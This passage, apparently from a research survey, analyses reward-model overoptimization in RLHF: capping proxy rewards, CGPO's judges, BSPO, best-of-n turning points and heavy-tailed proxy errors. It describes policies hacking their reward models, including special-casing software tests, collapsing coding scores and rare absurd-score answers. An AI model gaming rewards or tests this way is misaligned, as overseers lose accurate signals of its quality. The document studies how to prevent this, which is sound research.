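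In this version, one learned reward model replaced METEOR and the intent classifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. With a single proxy, there is nothing to balance, so the experiment tests the cap but not the other claimed advantage of constraints, that they determine the weights between several proxies.

The team set the threshold by running PPO several times without a KL penalty, noting the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaked in each run, and using the most conservative value. This protects against overoptimization in most runs, but a low threshold also reduces the gold reward somewhat if Moskovitz and colleagues' results carry over.

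Their one change to the multiplier was to replace its tanh function with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1. Training had few steps because the batches were large, and with tanh the multiplier stayed high for too long after the proxy had reached its threshold.

The delay occurs because the slope of the squashing function scales each update twice. The squashed multiplier is m = tanh(u), and training adjusts u. In Moskovitz and colleagues' pseudocode, the adjustment to u is proportional to the slope of tanh, which is 1 − m². The resulting change in m is scaled by the same factor again. Near m = 0 the factor is 1, but at m = 0.9 it is only 0.19, or 0.036 after squaring. A step that would move a multiplier from 0 to 0.1 therefore moves one at 0.9 by less than 0.004. The cut-off restores the full step, but it also removes damping that may have helped keep the multiplier stable.

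The cap held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. The team concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. Constrained PPO also had the least stable answer lengths, which varied unpredictably during training. Plain PPO's answers drifted towards the maximum length, and PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter ones.

The true reward can change while the average proxy reward stays steady. In the three-answer example, an average proxy reward of 0.81 is compatible with any true reward between −0.405 and 0.81, depending on how the policy mixes A, B and C. The KL objective favours one of these mixtures, but the policy may take many steps to reach it after its average proxy reward has hit the target. In a short run with an unstable multiplier, it may never settle. The experiment does not separate these causes, so it is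 unclear how much of the drift comes from capping a proxy and how much from this training method.

BSPO ended with the highest gold reward for all three proxy sizes. It restricts which answers the policy can benefit from, but does not limit the proxy reward. Its reward model learns to predict the next token in its own training data as well as the reward. If the policy picks a token that the reward model gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, training assigns a very low value to the text that follows. All other tokens keep their ordinary value.

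BSPO is based on the idea that a reward model is reliable on text like its training data. To check this, the team measured how often the proxy model agreed with the gold model in three PPO runs with different random seeds. The two models agreed on 72 to 76% of comparisons involving answers that stayed within the usual range of tokens, but on only 58 to 62% of those involving answers that left it. BSPO does not, however, protect against a reward model that misjudges familiar text. In the three-answer example, it would penalise C for being unlike the training data but would not limit how often the policy chose B, whereas a cap restrains both.

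The comparison has a common weakness, in that the team tested its new method against its own adaptation of a rival. It also used another model as the gold standard. In a separate test, GPT-4o compared answers in place of a human. After 158 training steps, BSPO's answers beat the starting model's 62% of the time, while plain PPO's did so 47% of the time. That test did not include constrained PPO.

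### Judges in place of thresholds

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, describe a larger-scale use of constraints. Their method, developed at Meta, is called constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO). Like Moskovitz and colleagues, they were worried about policies exploiting flawed reward models. But they constrain individual answers, using a collection of automatic judges:

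maximise average r, subject to every answer passing every judge, and KL ≤ a limit

Some judges are simple programs that run code against tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or check whether a response follows instructions such as writing exactly two paragraphs. Others are language models that check for false claims, unsafe content or needless refusals. Developers add judges to cover the reward model's known errors.

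In each round the policy writes one or more answers to every prompt, and an answer that fails any judge counts as a violation. In one of CGPO's three update rules, a violation gets a reward of 0. An answer that passes gets

σ(r(answer) − r(baseline answer)) × max(1 − log ratio / KL limit, 0)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, the baseline is a stored answer to the same prompt, and the log ratio compares the answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference. An answer that scores 2 points above the baseline gets 0.88 from the first factor, and one that scores 4 points above gets 0.98. Doubling the lead adds only 0.10, so extreme proxy rewards add little. If the log ratio is half the limit, the answer keeps half of the reward from the first factor, and at the limit it keeps nothing. Training then subtracts the batch's average reward, which turns the zero for a violation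 into a penalty.

The second rule discards answers that violate the constraints and trains on the highest-scoring answer that remains. The third trains the policy to prefer the best answer that passed over the worst one that failed. None of the rules needs a Lagrange multiplier, and Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the extra variable complicates training at scale.

Suppose the KL limit in the three-answer example is 1.59. If a judge always catches C, the policy can give answer B every time, with a divergence of 1.24 and a true reward of 1, compared with 0.50 under a cap on the proxy. But if the judge misses C, the policy that maximizes the proxy gives C 38% of the time and has a true reward of 0.17. CGPO does better than a cap when the developer knows how the proxy fails and can detect it, but a cap can still help with a failure that nobody has identified.

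The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on chat, instruction following, user engagement, safety, and mathematics and coding. CGPO used a reward model and judges chosen for each kind of task, while the PPO baseline used one reward model for everything. The largest differences were on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The scores below are fractions of problems solved, and CGPO's are for the update rule whose formula appears above.

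| Benchmark | Before reward training | PPO | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MBPP, no examples in the prompt | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| MBPP, four examples | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

PPO's scores collapsed when it was given no examples, which the team calls severe reward hacking. With four examples, its scores barely fell, and on MBPP they improved, so the policy could evidently still write code. A likely explanation is that it had begun to present its answers in a form that failed the tests, and the four examples corrected this. That is still a failure, since users rarely supply worked examples, but a narrower one than losing the ability to program.

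When the team removed all the judges but kept the update rule, performance on coding without examples fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as it had with PPO. This shows that the judges prevented the collapse, and it is stronger evidence than the comparison with PPO, where the reward models also differed. However, the coding judge ran unit tests, and so did the benchmarks. The experiment shows that an accurate check of part of the true reward, applied throughout training, can stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, but it is less informative about tasks that have no such check.

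The condition that every answer must pass is also weaker in practice than it appears. The safety judge was one of the constraints, but the same version of CGPO gave unsafe answers to 5% of a set of hostile prompts, compared with 3% for PPO. CGPO refused 4% of harmless requests, compared with 12% for PPO. A separate classifier scored the answers, so the training judge might have passed some of those counted as unsafe.

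### Few direct follow-ups

Few researchers have tried to replicate the original result. The Alpaca-7B test appears to be the only published test of Moskovitz and colleagues' method on a larger model. No experiment published through 2026 seems to have capped two or more proxies at their measured proxy points in a model larger than GPT-2.

Later work has mostly used constraints for other purposes. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) adopts CGPO as its training framework, but restates the main condition so that the probability of passing only has to be greater than zero. Taken literally, this condition could be met by a policy that gives one acceptable answer in a million.

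*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* learns directly from preference pairs, maximising a primary objective with a KL penalty while keeping secondary objectives above adjustable minimums. Li and colleagues allow several main objectives, combined with user-chosen weights, and treat the rest as constraints. In both cases, as in Safe RLHF, only the KL term limits how far the main objective is optimised, so a policy can still overoptimise it.

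## Is there always one point beyond which more proxy reward does harm?

A threshold on a proxy reward makes sense if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, and the threshold is much easier to find if this happens only once. Neither is guaranteed. Whether more proxy reward helps or harms depends on the covariance between the proxy reward and the true reward among the policy's current answers.

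### The covariance condition

At optimization pressure λ, the tilted policy gives answer y the probability p(y) = q(y) × exp(λr(y)) / Z. If λ rises slightly, log p(y) changes at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the current average proxy reward. Answers that score above the average gain probability and the rest lose it. The average true reward therefore changes at the rate

d(average R)/dλ = Σ p(y) × R(y) × (r(y) − r̄) = Cov(R, r)

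The covariance is positive when answers with above-average proxy rewards also tend to have above-average true rewards. The true reward peaks where the covariance changes from positive to negative, which happens once in the three-answer example.

| Optimization pressure | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
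| 1.57 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.17 | −0.44 |

At pressure 2, the average of r × R is 0.63 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.31. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.45, gives −0.14. The exact peak is at a pressure of 1.57 and a proxy reward of 0.80, rather than the rounded values of 1.6 and 0.81 used so far. The true reward at these two points differs by about 0.0001.

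As pressure increases, average true reward changes at a rate of Cov(R, r) and average proxy reward rises at a rate of Var(r). The slope of average true reward against average proxy reward is therefore Cov(R, r)/Var(r), which is also the slope from regressing true reward on proxy reward across the policy's current answers. At pressure 2 the slope is about −0.38, so raising the threshold by another 0.1 would lower average true reward by roughly 0.04.

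A strong correlation before training is little help in predicting where the peak is. In the example, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.80 under the reference policy, because C is too rare to affect the correlation much.

With many questions, the relevant covariance is computed within each question and then averaged over questions. Pooling all the answers can give the wrong sign. For example, if answers to easy questions are better and also get higher proxy rewards, the pooled covariance may be positive even if worse answers get higher proxy rewards on every question. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) draws this distinction because its main theorem concerns pressure on a pooled set of items, while RLHF and best-of-n usually apply pressure to each prompt separately.

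### Searching for the turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n and two variations on it. One of them, soft best-of-n, also draws n answers but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

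Their own method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers, 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. A developer can adjust μ smoothly, unlike the n in best-of-n, which must be a whole number. If the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the result is almost an exponential tilt, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher than the tilt's at the same average proxy reward. A developer can therefore preview different amounts of optimization without training a policy for each.

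Real proxy rewards are not uniform, so the analysis replaces each one with its rank u among the reference policy's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n picks an answer of rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. This is also an exponential tilt, with log u in place of the proxy reward and n − 1 as the pressure. By the same covariance condition, the true reward peaks where its covariance with log u is zero.

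Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n or μ increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that increasing n or μ always favours higher-ranked answers over lower-ranked ones, by an amount that grows with rank. Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline.

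In their toy example, the true reward of an answer at rank u is u¹²(1 − u), rescaled to have a maximum of 1. True reward peaks at about the 92nd percentile of proxy reward and falls to zero at the top. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)). It rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 and 13, then falls to 0.32 by n = 80.

*HedgeTune*, the algorithm that they built on the theorem, finds the turning point from a stored set of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to ranks. For any trial value of n, it then adds up

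true reward × (1/n + log u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹

over the answers. This sum estimates the slope of the true reward, and a standard root-finding method such as bisection locates the n at which it is zero. The algorithm needs no further access to the language model, and one set of labels serves for every n. But the labels count very unequally. At n = 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of answers, so among 1,000 labelled answers, roughly ten would determine half of the result.

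In one experiment, the team generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and altered the proxy so that it ranked the best summaries in reverse. When this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ still did about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Both methods were scored by the probability that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. The team built the failure into the proxy, so the experiment tests the search but doesn't show how often such failures occur.

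A more realistic experiment used Coste and colleagues' stored answers to 800 prompts. The team trained small proxy models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with and without 25% of the labels flipped, using four random seeds each. The rise and then fall in gold reward was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In some runs, the gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was to ignore the proxy. In others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at high n. The team had gold rewards for all of the roughly 10 million answers, so these runs do not show how well the search works with sparse labels.

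The final version of the work adds experiments on mathematics and reasoning. In their slides, Khalaf and colleagues say that HedgeTune needs only a "small set" of reward pairs. They report that it also avoided overoptimization on the question sets MMLU Pro and GPQA with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so true labels are easy to get.

### More than one peak

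The theorem is too strong as stated. It fails if the example includes a fourth answer, D, with a reference probability of 1 in 100,000, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1. The average true reward still peaks at 0.50 near pressure 1.57 and then falls to −0.49 near pressure 5, but it is back to 0.50 at pressure 8 and approaches 1 as D's probability approaches 1. The average therefore changes direction twice, even though the rewards are bounded and the policies are exponential tilts, which is a case the theorem is supposed to cover. The proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with the pressure.

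*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a correct version of this claim for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at proxy-reward rank u. The best-of-n curve, which plots average true reward against n, changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q rises and then falls, the curve has at most one peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first n where an extra answer no longer helps. If Q changes direction several times, the curve may too.

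The same reasoning applies to exponential tilts on a single question. In order of proxy reward, A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. This sequence rises and then falls, so there can be only one peak. Adding D makes the sequence 0, 1, −1, 1, which allows a second rise. Averaging over questions can also create extra turns, because questions with one peak each may peak at different pressures.

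When the true reward has several peaks, a threshold at the first one is safe but may be far from the best. In the four-answer example, a threshold of 0.80 gives a true reward of 0.50, while a threshold of 2.95 gives about 0.9. A search that stops at the first decline would miss the higher threshold, and a root-finder might return the low point between the peaks, where the slope is also zero. A developer can guard against the second mistake by checking the true reward on both sides of the point. The only comparable protection against missing a later rise is to optimize much further and buy labels there.

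### Proxies whose true reward never falls

Gui and colleagues found no peak in many of the cases they measured. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no curve showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy. But when one reward model saw only the answer, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

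They also examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model in public data with 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a different kind of test, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) saw the true reward fall in 19.3% of their reinforcement-learning experiments.

But a curve that is still rising at the end of a test may fall later. The gain from one more answer depends mainly on Q near rank 1 − 1/n, so a test with 32 answers barely measures Q in the top 0.1% of ranks. Gui and colleagues prove that changing Q only in the top fraction δ of ranks changes the best-of-n result by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. With n = 32 and δ = 0.001, that is about 3% of the range. Reinforcement learning can make these top-ranked answers common, and a flaw in the proxy there could then account for most of the result.

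If the true reward is still rising at the highest proxy reward tested, that value is the limit of the testing, not a proxy point. Setting the threshold there is a reasonable precaution, but the cap may prevent further gains in true reward, and more labels at higher proxy rewards could justify raising it.

The true reward can also level off. Proxies that only pass or fail an answer, such as software tests, are an example. For one question, the exponential tilt raises the share of passing answers but leaves the proportions among them unchanged. If p is the share that passes, the covariance is

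p × (1 − p) × (average true reward of passing answers − average true reward of failing answers)

With a pass/fail proxy, true reward does not peak at an intermediate pass rate, because the effect of more optimization never changes sign. If passing answers are better on average, optimization helps until every answer passes, and then has no effect. In that case, a cap below a 100% pass rate would only lower the true reward.

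This argument has two gaps. Questions differ in how quickly their pass rates rise, so the average over many questions can still peak. The model may also learn new ways to pass during training, such as special-casing the tests, which changes the mix of passing answers. Moskovitz and colleagues used a proxy of this kind, the intent classifier, and still measured a peak at 0.48. But half of their gold reward measured diversity, which this calculation doesn't cover because diversity depends on the whole set of replies.

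### Proxies that mislead from the start

If the covariance between proxy and true reward is negative under the reference policy, every small increase in proxy reward lowers the true reward. The best nearby threshold is then the reference policy's own average proxy reward, and the developer has no reason to train on that proxy. A floor above that average would make the policy worse. The developer can test for this before training by collecting true labels on the reference policy's answers, although determining the sign of a covariance close to zero takes many labels.

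Even if the covariance is negative at the start, the true reward may recover later, as in the runs where the gold reward fell and then rose. To benefit, the developer would have to keep training while the true labels got worse. Without evidence about answers at much higher proxy rewards, the developer would be gambling on a recovery.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a failure that no threshold on the average can prevent. It arises when the error in the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

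Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x ≥ 1. One answer in a million then scores above 1,000, and these answers average 2,000. If the policy gives such answers once in every 2,000 replies, its average proxy reward rises by about 1, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0026. The policy can get the same increase from answers that score above a million, with a divergence of about 0.000006. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, raising its average by one standard deviation would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

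Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, with a heavy-tailed proxy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is not also heavy-tailed, such a policy gets no more true reward on average than the reference.

A policy can raise its average proxy reward by behaving like the reference policy almost always and very occasionally giving an answer with an absurdly high score. In ordinary RLHF, this is just one of many ways to score well. Kwa and colleagues expect it to be more of a problem when the objective stops rewarding the proxy beyond some amount, because the policy can then do better only by lowering its KL divergence from the reference policy. Training toward a target θ has exactly this form, and occasional absurd scores are the way to reach θ with the least divergence. The average proxy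 reward would be on target and the divergence close to zero, but the true reward would not have improved, and changing θ would not help.

Bounding the proxy reward before averaging it, as CGPO does with a sigmoid, removes the problem. This is usually harmless when the score is only a stand-in. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can distort training when large values are real, as with a trading system's profits, because a clipped reward gives the system no reason to avoid a huge loss.

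Best-of-n behaves differently because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. For a bounded true reward with independent errors, Gui and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the tail of the errors:

| Errors in the proxy | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards its maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the level of a random answer |

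If errors are heavy-tailed and some n beats choosing at random, the true reward peaks and then falls, but the peak may come at a very large n. In simulations with Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, the true reward had passed its peak by n = 512 when the distribution had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but was still rising at that point when it had 30.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Both models are now old and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so newer proxies need their own tests.

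Overoptimization can also happen when the proxy's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can rise without limit if it is unbounded and the error is both light-tailed and independent of it. But real reward models appear light-tailed and policies still overoptimize them, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

Gui and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors are normally distributed but larger at some levels of true reward than at others, the highest proxy rewards eventually go to answers at the level with the largest errors. When bad answers have the largest errors, best-of-n can end up worse than a random choice. In one simulation that failed this way, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to whether a threshold is needed.

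### Errors that do no harm

A proxy can also be wrong about many answers without creating a peak. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how they affect the growth of true reward during policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their analysis, training raises an answer's log-weight at the rate

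probability of the answer × (its proxy reward − average proxy reward)

An error in an answer's proxy reward is usually benign if that reward is below the policy's starting average. Training makes that answer less likely however large the error is, which does little harm unless the answer was one of the best available.

An error can also be benign because the answer is very unlikely at the start, but this depends on how long training runs. In the three-answer example, C begins at 1% and eventually takes over. In the paper's theorem, the starting probability low enough to guarantee a negligible effect shrinks exponentially with training time. For a maximum reward error of 2 and a policy change of at most 0.01, it is about 5 in 10 million after one unit of time and about 2 in 100 billion after two. An early cap can therefore keep some errors harmless that would become harmful with longer training.

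Errors in the proxy help when they steer training away from mediocre answers. Suppose a policy gives a good answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 49% of the time and a bad one (0) 50% of the time. The average true reward is 0.255. Training on the true reward raises the log-weight of the good answer at a rate of 0.01 × 0.745 = 0.007, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.49 × 0.245 = 0.12, about 16 times as fast. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average proxy reward is only 0.01. Training on the proxy then raises the good answer's log-weight at a rate of 0.0099 and lowers the mediocre answer's.

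The benefit is faster training. Once training has found the best policy for a given KL divergence, no proxy can beat the true reward. Shang and colleagues prove their results for a simplified case with one question, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. In experiments with real language models, ranking measures that accounted for how harmful errors were usually predicted performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

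The proxy point depends on the proxy, the reference policy that training starts from, and the training method. A new reference policy may give C often enough for the proxy's error on it to matter immediately, or give good answers so often that mediocre ones no longer slow training down. A developer who changes the reference policy therefore needs to check the old threshold against the true reward again, even if the reward model is the same.

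## How is the threshold found by checking the true reward?

Moskovitz and colleagues found thresholds for their GPT-2 policy in two ways. The first was to train policies until they got worse, find where the gold reward had peaked, and train a new policy to that point. The second was to move the thresholds during a single run. Both require measuring the gold reward repeatedly during training.

### Fitting a surface

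The first procedure starts with ten PPO runs, five that maximise only the METEOR score and five that maximise only the intent score. The runs have no KL penalty because they need to go past the peak in the gold reward to reveal it. At intervals in each run, the team recorded the gold reward and the average METEOR and intent scores. In both sets of runs, the gold reward rose and then fell.

This gives a separate peak for each proxy, but the final policy trains on both. The team therefore pooled the measurements and fitted a surface that predicts the gold reward from the two proxy scores. The surface is a polynomial of degree 10, a sum of terms such as intent³ × METEOR⁴ whose powers add up to at most 10. With two proxies it has 66 coefficients, which are set to minimize the squared error of the predictions.

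A polynomial this flexible can take absurd values where there is no data. To avoid choosing one of these values, the team estimated how densely the measurements covered each region by placing a small bell-shaped bump on each measurement and adding the bumps up. They masked the surface wherever the density was below 50 per square unit and took the highest remaining point. They call this masking "purely heuristic".

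The resulting thresholds, used in the main experiments, were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. This pair was predicted from the fitted surface, and none of the ten runs reached it. Each run optimized only one proxy, so the measurements lie along two groups of paths from the same starting point, and the fit has to interpolate between them. A developer could cover more of the area between them by adding runs that train on both proxies with different weights.

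The search runs also differ from the training that uses their result, because they ignored the KL divergence, while ξ-PPO, the version that holds each proxy at a target, minimizes it. Two policies can have the same proxy averages but different true rewards, so a peak measured with one method may not carry over to the other. It seems to have carried over fairly well here, because thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse policies.

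### Why separate peaks mislead

Suppose training has raised two proxies by x and y above the reference policy's scores, and

true reward = 2 − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

The true reward starts at 0 and peaks at 2, when x and y are both 1. Suppose we train on the first proxy alone, and the two proxies are correlated, so that each unit of x brings half a unit of y. The true reward then peaks at x = 1.2. Raising x beyond 1 does harm, but y is only 0.5 at that point, so the policy still gains from raising y. By symmetry, a run on the second proxy peaks at y = 1.2. Using these peaks as thresholds would set both 20% too high.

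With a negative correlation, the error is in the opposite direction. If each unit of x lowers y by half a unit, the separate peak is at x = 0.4.

The joint peak can also move when training on one proxy leaves the other unchanged. For example, if both proxies give higher scores to longer answers, their combined effect might make answers harmfully long even if the extra length from either one alone would be harmless.

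Moskovitz and colleagues found that the joint peak differed from the separate peaks, and that ξ-PPO earned a higher gold reward with the joint thresholds, which is a good reason to measure proxies together. But they studied only one pair of proxies and didn't vary the correlation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shift the correlation caused.

### Moving the thresholds during one run

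The second procedure, *NM-PPO*, uses Nelder and Mead's 1965 search method, which needs only the value of a function at chosen points, not its slope. For two thresholds, the search keeps a triangle whose corners are each a pair of thresholds. To score a corner, the team trains the policy with ξ-PPO until its proxy averages reach that pair, then measures the gold reward.

Each move tries to replace the worst corner. (The paper's printed pseudocode has its inequalities the right way round for finding a minimum. Here, higher is better.)

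1. Reflection: flip the worst corner through the midpoint of the other two. If the new point beats the middle corner but not the best, it replaces the worst.
2. Expansion: if the reflected point beats even the best corner, try a point twice as far from the midpoint. Keep the farther point if it also beats the best corner, and otherwise keep the reflected one.
3. Contraction: if the reflected point doesn't beat the middle corner, try the point halfway between the worst corner and the midpoint. Keep it if it beats the worst corner.
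4. Shrinkage: if contraction fails too, move the middle and worst corners halfway towards the best.

Suppose the search uses the true reward from the last example and starts from the corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4), which have true rewards of 0, 0.75 and 0.64.

| Move | Worst corner | Points tried, with true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4): 1.39, then (0.75, 0.6): 1.78 | Expansion |
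| 2 | (0, 0.4) | (1.25, 0.2): 1.30 | Reflection |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.8): 1.71 | Reflection |
| 4 | (1.25, 0.2) | (1.0, 1.2): 1.96, then (0.88, 1.7): 1.49 | Reflection, after a failed expansion |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.8) | (0.25, 1.0): 1.44, then (1.19, 0.85): 1.94 | Contraction |

After eleven trials, counting the three starting corners, the search has found a pair with a true reward of 1.96 out of a possible 2.

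A language model takes a long time to reach each new pair of thresholds, so the team started the triangle close to the untrained policy's scores. When they started it farther away, the search produced pairs that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

They also limited each trial to one eighth of the run's 256,000 training steps, which is 32,000 steps, or 25 rounds of 1,280 replies. If every trial used its full allowance, only eight would fit, and the search in the table would end during move 4. When a policy reached this limit before meeting its thresholds, the team measured its gold reward at that point, and the search recorded the score for thresholds the policy had never met.

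The search reused an old score if both proposed thresholds were within 5% of a pair the policy had already reached. This saves training but limits precision, and a 5% tolerance is not negligible when missing the thresholds by 10% already did harm.

### How well the search worked

The first procedure takes ten search runs and a final run, each of 128,000 steps, for a total of about 1.4 million. NM-PPO used 256,000 steps, about 82% fewer, and took roughly 20 hours on one chip instead of 88 to 110. Moskovitz and colleagues report that it still earned a strong gold reward. Their comparison counts training steps, but the number of true-reward checks could matter more with human judges.

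In one plotted run, the triangle converged on a local maximum of the fitted surface, while another run found the highest peak. The surface is a degree-10 polynomial, which can have bumps that reflect only noise. But the search used fresh gold measurements rather than the surface, so if it stopped at the lower peak, that is some evidence that the peak is real. The search could also have stalled there because it kept reusing old scores.

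The team cautions that the policy can reach only a fairly small region of threshold pairs, so there is a moderate chance that one of the three starting corners was already good. Comparing the search's result with a few randomly chosen pairs from the same region would show how much the search added.

An appendix reports a test that added BLEU as a third proxy. NM-PPO again beat PPO, which had 15 tuning runs, while using a third as many training steps. If PPO's runs were as long as before, a third is about 680,000 steps, more than two and a half times what the search used for two proxies. BLEU was already part of the gold reward, so unless the team changed the gold reward for this test, training on BLEU would have raised the gold reward partly by definition.

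### Noisy checks

The gold reward in these experiments was automatic, so human disagreement did not affect it. If people instead judged 100 answers at each trial as acceptable or not, and about half were acceptable, the measured rate would have a standard error of 0.05. If one pair of thresholds had a true rate 0.03 higher than another's, the worse pair would still score higher about a third of the time.

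Picking the highest of several noisy measurements also makes the winner look better than it is. If eight pairs are equally good, the highest measured rate will be about 0.07 too high on average. Judging the winner again with fresh labels corrects this estimate, but cannot show whether a rejected pair was better.

Nelder-Mead search handles noise badly. If a corner gets a lucky score, it may remain the best while the other corners shrink towards it, and the 5% rule prevents it from being measured again. *NLPNMS Call*, the manual page for SAS's commercial implementation, warns that the function must be continuous and that the method calls it many times. NM-PPO reuses scores within 5%, which makes the function jump at the edge of each tolerance band, and it may have time for only eight calls.

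Surface fitting pools many measurements, so one lucky score matters less. But the surface has 66 coefficients, so it can easily fit noise, and measurements from the same run tend to share errors. A quadratic surface has only six coefficients and might give a steadier peak, although it could not represent two separate peaks.

For a single proxy, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* set the threshold at the lowest peak from several runs, so noise is more likely to make it too low than too high.

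A small error in a threshold often lowers the true reward only slightly, because the true reward is nearly flat around a smooth peak. In the example with x and y, setting both thresholds 10% too high lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.98, while setting them 50% too high lowers it to 1.5.

### More proxies

Surface fitting quickly gets harder as the number of proxies grows. Five runs per proxy is manageable, but a degree-10 polynomial needs 286 coefficients for three proxies and 3,003 for five. The measurements would still lie along one bundle of paths per proxy, in a space that gains a dimension with each added proxy.

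Nelder-Mead search needs one more starting point than there are thresholds. With seven proxies, evaluating the starting points would use all eight full-length trials.

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest *Bayesian optimization* as an alternative. It fits a model that predicts the score at each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is, then tries a setting that looks promising or informative. This suits the problem because each trial takes a lot of resources and the model can allow for noise. However, no published work through 2026 appears to have used it to set proxy thresholds.

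The closest studies optimise something other than the threshold. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) optimises the shape of the reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) used a version of Bayesian optimisation that learns from preferences as a baseline on a standard mathematical test function, and found it computationally infeasible in 50 dimensions. That is unlikely to be a problem here, because the search has one dimension per proxy and few developers would cap 50 proxies.

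### The cost of overshooting

Locating the peak in true reward requires measurements on both sides of it, so at least one policy has to go past it. With GPT-2 writing small talk, this wastes some computing time and produces a few bad replies. If the model could run code or use the internet, the first procedure would require the developer to train several policies to exploit their proxies, with no KL penalty, and to contain them.

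NM-PPO may overshoot less because it starts near the untrained policy and works outwards, but in the worked example it still tried a threshold of 1.7 when the best value was 1. Any overshoot also affects the policy that the developer intends to keep, and returning the proxy averages to an earlier pair of thresholds may not undo what the policy learned while exceeding those thresholds. A developer could reduce this risk by saving a checkpoint before each trial and restarting from the best one.

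### Tuning weights on stored answers

A developer can avoid these runs by scoring a stored set of answers and calculating which ones each setting would favour. HedgeTune does this for a single number, such as the n in best-of-n. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the idea to several weights. With one proxy, their policy is

p(y) = q(y)^α × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here β is the optimization pressure, and a larger α shifts the policy further towards answers that the reference policy already gives often. When α is 1, the policy is the ordinary exponential tilt.

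Adjusting the extra weight α can raise the true reward a lot. In the three-answer example, with α fixed at 1, the best β is 1.57 and the true reward is 0.50. With α = 5 and β = 10, the policy gives the good answer B 99.5% of the time and the true reward is 0.99. Raising α makes the confidently wrong answer C so rare that the proxy's error on it hardly matters. This works because B was fairly common to begin with. If the good answer had been rare, a large α would have made it even rarer.

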